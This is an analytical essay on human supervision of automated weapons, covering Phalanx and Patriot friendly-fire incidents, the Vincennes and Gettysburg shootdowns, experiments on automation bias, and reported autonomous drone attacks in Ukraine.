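Phalanx rates well on all three criteria when it protects a ship at sea. The task is narrow because few things other than a missile fly towards a warship just above the waves at 300 metres a second. There are usually few civilians within a mile. The harm from an error is mostly local, and the magazine limits it further because its 1,550 rounds last only 31 seconds at the slower rate of fire and 21 at the faster. An operator can switch off the gun, but probably not before the first burst ends.

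*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives similar reasons why Phalanx and a comparable gun, Goalkeeper, have raised fewer concerns than newer autonomous weapons: the guns stay in one place, their users are beside them, and their target profiles are simple. A gun on a ship does move, and its surroundings change when the ship goes from the open ocean into a strait or harbour, but its users travel with it and can change its mode when they notice the difference.

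A more sceptical study, *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and argued that their use has made a reduced human role in targeting seem normal and appropriate. This is a serious objection to treating an operator with two seconds to react as proof of human control. The objection is weaker when a crew chooses to switch on a gun for a few minutes, in a known place, during an attack. How much control that choice gives the crew depends heavily on whether they know what else is nearby.

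### Two errors with Phalanx

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi-held territory when gunfire from a friendly ship hit it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the rounds to the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away. The Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and can draw a missile off course. The Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had lost so much energy that they only left dents, but one went through thin metal and across a guest berth. No one was hurt.

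Accounts differ on when the Phalanx fired. The Department of Defense places it during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down a Silkworm missile. *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) places the Silkworm attack before dawn and the Phalanx burst that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. In this version, the Missouri launched its chaff because the crew of another British ship raised a false alarm after mistaking smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a missile launch.

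The official account calls the burst a malfunction. But the gun may have worked as designed, since chaff is meant to look like a target to radar. In that case, one ship's defence would have set off another's. The error also weakens the assumption that harm stays within a mile of the gun, because rounds that miss keep going and can reach a neighbouring ship well outside Phalanx's useful range. The practical remedy is to coordinate decoys and guns across a group of ships, or to restrict the directions in which each gun may fire.

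The other error happened in the Pacific on 4 June 1996 (3 June in Hawaii). A US Navy A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the crew of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to practise with Phalanx, but the gun shot down the aircraft. Its two aviators ejected, and the Japanese crew rescued them within minutes. A Japanese official at first suspected a mechanical failure, and defence officials said the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the plane.

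A Japanese investigation blamed human error instead, according to the Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain had failed to notice the mistake. This was a failure of supervision, but it also shows how much an automatic gun depends on when it is given permission to fire. If its radar can pick up more than one object, an order given too early may let it attack the wrong one.

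How early the order to fire came depends on the distance between the aircraft and the target it was towing, which was never clear. American officials put it at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese official said that the cable was only 100 metres long, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been 23 seconds behind at the longer distance and about half a second behind at the shorter one. A careful officer could have waited 23 seconds, but no officer could have safely timed the order to within half a second, and in that case the crew should not have used live ammunition at all.

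### Vincennes: a person misreads the machine

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when its crew detected Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The crew misinterpreted the data from Aegis and concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that investigators thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

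CNAS attributes the error to the commanders' cognitive overload and suggests that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented it. The overload explanation is strong, because the computer had the right altitude and speed but the crew did not absorb them. A clear warning that the aircraft was climbing might have changed the captain's mind.

This does not mean that Aegis should have made the lethal decision. A rule to attack any unidentified aircraft within a certain distance might also have destroyed the airliner. Sparing everything in a civilian corridor would have protected the passengers, but an enemy pilot could have exploited that rule. The task was much more complex than shooting at a missile flying just above the waves, because someone had to judge what an aircraft was and what its pilot intended. The environment was also worse, because a battle was under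 way near civilian air traffic.

Ding (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four case studies for the theory that military accidents can result from a gap between the people who develop software and those who use it in combat. Even an accurate display can be hard to read correctly in battle. On this view, more training or more autonomy would not be enough unless designers also learned how crews work.

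### The Red Sea and the Gettysburg

The campaign by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, against ships in the Red Sea gave these defences their longest recent test. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported, based on a Navy investigation, that the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and December 2024. Crews sometimes had only seconds to decide, according to Fortune (2024). In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before its Phalanx shot it down, US officials said. The Navy had bought the gun for this situation, in which the outer defences have missed and there is no time for anything else.

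The threat continued into 2025. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts faced ballistic missiles, anti-ship missiles and attack drones during a campaign that included tens of continuous days of intense combat. Such a long period of danger exhausts crews, which favours automation, but the equipment must also work for months, and equipment on one of the escorts failed to do so.

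Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the Truman. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected just in time. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. They also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

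Several safeguards had failed before anyone made the decision. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which exchanges signals with an aircraft to establish whether it is friendly, had been breaking down repeatedly, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land. Some of its crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier.

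The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), likewise attributes the shootdown to too little training together, poor cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

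A machine with the same inputs might well have fired too. A person had the advantage of other evidence, such as the flight schedule and the pilots' voices, and the investigators judged the decision wrong given all the information available to the captain. But he had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain his understanding of it. After the first launch, someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer responsible did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

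The two launches came about a minute apart. At that rate, several more could have followed in five minutes without an order to stop, although the crew fired only twice. Requiring a person's approval prevents repeated errors only if that person learns of the first error in time and acts on it.

The same fault could have caused errors on several ships, even with a person in charge of each one. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system.

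Human control makes it easier to say who decided, but it does not guarantee that anyone will publicly answer for the result. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that, after the Vincennes shootdown, the Pentagon approved the findings and had an administrative censure withdrawn. The Gettysburg's captain left his command in January 2025. Air Force Times links his departure to the incident, while the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes a handover after about two years in the post. The Navy says it held those involved accountable, but has kept their names and any punishments secret.

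In these four cases, the errors with Phalanx killed no one, while a human decision on the Vincennes killed 290 people. This does not show that the gun is more accurate, because no one has counted how often each kind of decision was right, and a missile that can destroy an airliner nine miles away has a much larger scope of impact than a gun with a range of one mile. The cases more strongly support using automatic fire in the last mile, where a person cannot respond in time. Farther out, and especially near friendly or civilian aircraft, the crew usually has more to gain from checking the target. The US Army's Patriot missiles had the same problem over land in 2003.

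### Decoys, jamming and distance

A ship can sometimes defeat a missile without shooting at it. Besides chaff, it can use flares, which give heat sensors a false target, and jamming, which disrupts the missile's guidance with radio signals. A diagram of American defences in 1991 in the Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* shows chaff and jamming at less than two miles, just before the missile comes within Phalanx's range. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, chaff and flares confused the Silkworm that Iraq fired at the Missouri, so it crossed close behind the ship before the Gloucester shot it down.

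A false alarm wastes only some chaff or radio power, so a crew can use these measures automatically, or on weaker evidence than it would need for a missile launch. But they do not destroy the incoming missile, which may miss one ship and hit another. This probably happened in the Falklands War of 1982, when missiles that chaff had drawn away from a British warship hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor and killed 12 people. The Jarrett's burst shows another way a decoy can endanger a nearby ship. A decoy also works only against a sensor it can fool, so a crew needs a gun or missile in reserve.

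Moving away from the threat also carries risks. In April 2025 the Truman turned sharply to evade a ballistic missile, and a Super Hornet and the tractor towing it went overboard, though investigators mainly blamed the jet's brakes. A ship would be safer outside the missile's range, but it cannot always stay there if it has to shell a coast or protect merchant vessels. Within that range, moving farther from the coast does not extend the ship's radar horizon, so a missile flying at 5 metres still appears about 28 km from the ship.

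Putting the radar on an aircraft gives the crew much more time. By the same formula, an aircraft at 8,000 metres could detect that missile from up to about 380 km away. Even if it detected the missile at only half that distance from the ship, the crew would have more than ten minutes at 300 metres a second, enough to compare reports, call other ships and keep friendly aircraft clear. Early warning therefore reduces the pressure to delegate the decision to a machine more than a faster gun would, provided that the warning arrives. On the night of the Gettysburg's error, the E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

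## Patriot missiles in a crowded sky, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's closest equivalent to Aegis. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had much the same task as sailors defending a ship, but the sky around them was full of friendly aircraft. Comparing Patriot with Aegis therefore helps to show how much the environment matters.

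### How the Army came to rely on automatic fire

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks objects, classifies them and identifies threats, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for missiles. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were advised not to use automatic mode.

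That changed when the Army began using Patriot against short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks its use against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 left the Army with unwarranted trust in automatic mode. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2002 its guidance made automatic fire the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

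In 2003 Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

### The Tornado

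At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003 (23 March in Kuwait), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (UK Ministry of Defence, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*, 2003).

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the official account. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (friend-or-foe) query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

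The RAF board of inquiry found many contributory causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that the descending Tornado matched them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for its return, but the planners had set these without taking the Patriots' positions into account.

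### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last email home he had named Patriots as one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

There are two accounts of how it happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official one, from US Central Command. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front did too. Each identification made the others seem more certain, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

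In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found White's jet instead.

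The accounts agree that several crews mistakenly believed there was a missile, but disagree on whether anyone intended to fire. Hawley's version explains more, since the official summary did not establish why the operators were fooled. If his version is right, a measure meant to give people more control failed because an officer forgot, or did not know, what his order would make the machine do. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

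### The same task in a different environment

Like Phalanx, Patriot classified objects mainly by how they flew, though its software also factored in whether they answered an IFF query. Those few features are often enough at sea but were not enough near a Kuwaiti air base, where friendly aircraft descended towards the batteries all day.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board put at 4,000 to 1. If the software had mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and about four in five missiles on the screens would actually have been friendly aircraft. With 100 friendly flights and the same nine missiles, it would have produced 0.1 false missiles on average, and a crew could have trusted almost every warning.

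The real rate of wrongful engagements was much lower than in this example. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, although some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several. A test with a few hundred flights would probably have revealed nothing wrong. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and there may also have been misidentifications that did not end in a launch. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that a journalist who had accompanied a battery found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

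The enemy did little to make this environment difficult. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that coalition forces quickly won control of the air, so crews who had prepared for many missiles were mostly watching their own side's aircraft. Those aircraft relied mainly on IFF for protection, but the Defense Science Board found that its encrypted version performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

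Sharing data between batteries did not reliably prevent mistakes either. The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little contact with other units to correct its mistake, but in the official account of the F/A-18 shootdown, contact between crews reinforced the error. A second report helps only if it rests on separate evidence, and two Patriot radars running similar software may be wrong for the same reason. A pilot's voice on the radio would have been better evidence. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing called for equipment that would let air-defence controllers talk directly to aircraft.

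The comparison with ships is imperfect because a Patriot missile reaches much farther than a Phalanx round, so the scope of an error is larger. The crowded sky also made the task more complex, because crews had to distinguish friendly aircraft from missiles as well as detect missiles. But Patriot did its main task well, stopping nine missiles, and the crowding is most of the reason it also killed three airmen from its own side.

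### Why the crews did not stop the launches

The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute, far longer than Phalanx has. That is enough time to ask another unit about an object on the screen, but only if the radio works and someone at the other end knows the answer. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply, which could have meant either a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

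Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board of inquiry thought the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting looks very dangerous to people who believe a missile is about to hit them. The Army had also taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. In its briefing, the Army acknowledged that after 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air.

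Long hours of watching make this worse. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that they are slow to notice when something unusual happens and slow to take over. He had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper.

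Automation bias is therefore a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. A more sceptical crew with the same screen, rules and broken radio links might also have fired at the Tornado. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot accident, the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

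### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can separate automation bias from the other causes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times, and then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

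Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more makes them aware of its limits. But their measure includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so it reflects how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

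A newer experiment measured errors directly. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

| Measure | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
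| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same error when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change to a correct answer on the AI's advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, but that result is harder to interpret because people may keep an answer out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

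The experiment does not prove that military training caused the difference. Only 45 per cent of the cadets contacted took part, they knew more about AI than the public did, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at the task in practice, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Both experiments were also easier than a Patriot crew's job in important ways. Participants made their own judgement before they saw the AI's, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado began with the computer's label. No one's life was at risk, and no one had been on watch all night. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, while a Patriot crew might see very few errors from its computer. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it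 is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The same problem could affect officers who approve lists of targets made by AI.

### Can training and organisation repair supervision?

The Army may be able to fix the problem, since its own practices helped cause it. The CSET study supports this view by comparing Patriot with Aegis. The two systems have very similar automatic functions, but the Army trained its crews to trust the machine, while the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track and warned them that IFF might fail. The study attributes the 2003 deaths partly to the Army's approach. But the Navy's approach did not prevent the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, and one Navy training manual instructed crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come. The study compares only a few accidents, which happened in different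 surroundings, so it cannot show which approach is safer overall.

Patriot's later record partly supports the optimist. Hawley reports that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

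After White's death the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. The lack of further shootdowns in Iraq therefore does not show that the training worked. In August 2024 Ukraine investigated whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s, DefenseMirror reported.

Crews also cannot carry out some of the remedies themselves. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that by the time a weapon enters service, its design has largely determined the conditions for oversight, so the military should examine them before it signs a contract. Patriot's automatic mode fits this argument, since Hawley complains that it gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Replacing equipment can also be slow. In 2005 the Defense Science Board called for urgent repairs to IFF, but the services were still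 introducing its successor, Mode 5, in 2014, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

### Misidentifications in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es amid attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a ground battery such as Patriot, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reported that Iranian pilots later said their own raid had caused the confusion.

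On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", again after drone and missile attacks. The pilot survived, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Investigators have not published the causes of either incident. If pilots did choose these targets themselves, then people can also choose the wrong target in a crowded and threatening sky, and replacing the machine with a person would not be enough to make it safe.

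### When supervision works

A supervisor needs enough time to obtain separate evidence that could show the machine is wrong. An unanswered IFF query could not do this. The supervisor also needs practice with false alarms, permission to hold fire, and controls with obvious effects, so that an order to get ready does not launch a missile. Hawley adds that crews should learn from experience when to trust a system and when to check it, and should train on hard cases instead of rote drills.

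These conditions are easier to meet for aircraft than for ballistic missiles. The Air Force's control over Patriot launches adds a second check, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. During a large missile attack, requiring human approval for every shot could let some missiles through, and Hawley accepts near-autonomous fire then. A military might therefore allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else. That rule would have protected the Tornado if the person approving had better information than the crew. It would not have protected the F/A-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile.

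Some of the best safeguards work before a crew has to make a decision. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the RAF board wanted narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings also asked for every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any IFF query during its flight, so this test would probably have revealed the fault before the aircraft reached Iraq.

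## Drones that search for their own targets: from Harpy to Ukraine

Phalanx and Patriot fire at things that approach them, whereas a loitering munition searches for its target. It is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. Its safety therefore depends on everything it might encounter while searching. Israel's Harpy has been used this way against radars for decades. More recently, drones that recognise targets by camera have reportedly killed soldiers and civilians in Ukraine.

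### A weapon that hunts radars

Before launching Harpy, an operator sets the area it will search and the radio frequencies it will respond to, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Harpy can then circle for up to nine hours and dive at any radar that transmits on those frequencies. The crew doesn't need to know where the enemy's radars are, or whether there are any. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes the drone as "fully autonomous".

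The long flight is useful because air-defence crews often switch off their radars to avoid detection, and a missile with a few minutes of fuel may then find nothing. Kayser and Pletsch explain that an autonomous weapon can wait and attack as soon as the radar comes back on. If the crew leaves the radar off, they can't use it against aircraft.

Harpy searches a very large area for a very simple target profile, the signal of an air-defence radar. This works because few civilian objects transmit a similar signal, so even a thousand square kilometres may contain almost nothing that Harpy could mistake for a radar. CEPA considers Harpy's behaviour predictable because an operator sets the area and frequencies in advance, but still sees a risk to bystanders. The radar's signal doesn't show what is next to it. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a radar on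 the roof of a school or hospital, which a radar-homing missile would attack like any other.

Few countries copied Harpy, which is odd because its technology is old. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre could name only one other fully autonomous weapon in use in 2014, a mine that releases a torpedo. The US Navy fielded an anti-ship missile in the 1980s that searched for Soviet warships beyond the horizon, but withdrew it in the 1990s. Officers told Scharre that no one had really understood how to use it. Crews had no idea where to fire it unless they knew where the enemy ships were, and then they could have used an ordinary homing missile.

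Scharre concluded that militaries prefer to keep a person connected to the weapon because mistakes kill the wrong people and waste expensive munitions. Harpy's successor, Harop, has a person in the loop. But this preference depends on the radio link working and the weapon being expensive. In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's links, and drones are cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

### From radio signals to camera images

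A parked lorry emits no radar signal, so a weapon has to recognise it some other way. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a smaller munition that has a camera and an infrared sensor as well as a radar seeker, and can search automatically for "targets of all types". Kayser and Pletsch report that in practice a person watches its video and approves each attack, and it is unclear what the advertised autonomous mode does. They add that manufacturers could easily remove the approval step from many such weapons.

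Camera recognition makes the task more complex. Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images, and it derives its own patterns from them. Often no one can say exactly which features of an image will trigger an attack, whereas an operator can read Harpy's frequency setting. The training images also have to resemble the battlefield, where enemies use camouflage and vehicles are muddy, damaged or half hidden. Even perfect recognition of a lorry would not reveal whether it was carrying soldiers or refugees.

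Many of these weapons are designed for places where such distinctions matter most. An ICRC (2023) analysis of a study of 24 loitering munitions found that 14 had target profiles for attacking people and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. These figures include munitions with a human operator, so they indicate where armies might use autonomy but don't measure how often they do.

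News reports often call a drone autonomous when it only guides itself to a target that a person has chosen. Ukrainians call this "last mile" guidance. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and locks on, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way even if jamming cuts the link. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes a similar system for air defence, in which an operator selects an incoming drone and authorises the attack, and an interceptor does nearly everything else. In both cases, a person makes the lethal decision, as with a homing missile.

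A drone that guides itself to a vehicle chosen by a person can still lose that vehicle and follow another. A drone that searches for its own target can also choose the wrong one to begin with, because nobody has looked at the target before the attack. Most Ukrainian drones with AI do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. But reports published in 2026 describe two attacks, one Ukrainian and one Russian, with drones built to choose their own targets.

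### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test about two years earlier. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to his account in dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which software searched for targets.

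No one could see what the drones saw or call them back. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Piloted drones later inspected the area, and he described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

After people chose the section of front and the time of launch, the machines selected their own targets there. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the software had to detect people and vehicles but did not have to tell enemies from anyone else. The safety of the test therefore depended on the belief that only Russian soldiers were in the area.

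The evidence is thin. According to Glavnoe.in.ua, a military unit ran the test and Kokhanovskyy was not present. He also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The inspection could show that soldiers were dead, but at a front under constant fire it could not easily show what had killed them, or whether any had already been wounded or were trying to surrender. The date is also uncertain, since Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main one near Bakhmut was in 2023.

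Kyiv had not confirmed the test by August, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). This is weak evidence against the test, because a government would have good reason not to confirm something its own rules forbid. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, Ukrainian flight instructor Roman Svitan described the mode as a fallback that software activates when a drone loses its link, far enough beyond Ukrainian positions not to endanger friendly troops. Kokhanovskyy, by contrast, described drones that people had deliberately sent to search without any link.

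It is also unclear how well the test worked. A few hits from ten drones is a modest result, but without video of the other drones, outsiders cannot tell whether they attacked nothing, missed, or hit something no one counted. An academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. Kokhanovskyy instead blames existing restrictions for the project's lack of progress.

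### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team.

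According to these sources, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. There it was supposed to use its training to pick the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, but it never reached that point. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore probably the drone's failure to navigate around a building rather than any failure to tell a civilian from a soldier.

The evidence is better than for the Bakhmut test because there is wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without transmitting. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found stored images of the terrain for navigation and code that listed types of target, including propane tanks. The code is the strongest evidence that the drones searched for their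 own targets, because a drone without an antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates and a minicomputer might only be navigating.

But journalists could check only part of this. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, reports that the wreckage the reporters photographed came from two drones other than the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed what the module was, but that does not establish what software ran on it. The account of the code comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

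The experts also describe the weapon differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said machines were "making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Both may be right, since people chose the gas station and the machine was to choose which part of it to strike.

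| Weapon | What people chose | What the machine chose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with last-mile guidance | A particular vehicle or other target | The path to it |
| Harpy | An area and a range of radio frequencies | Which radar to attack |
| Drones in the Bakhmut test, as reported | A section of the front | Which people and vehicles to attack |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, as reported | A particular gas station | Which object there to attack, probably a propane tank |

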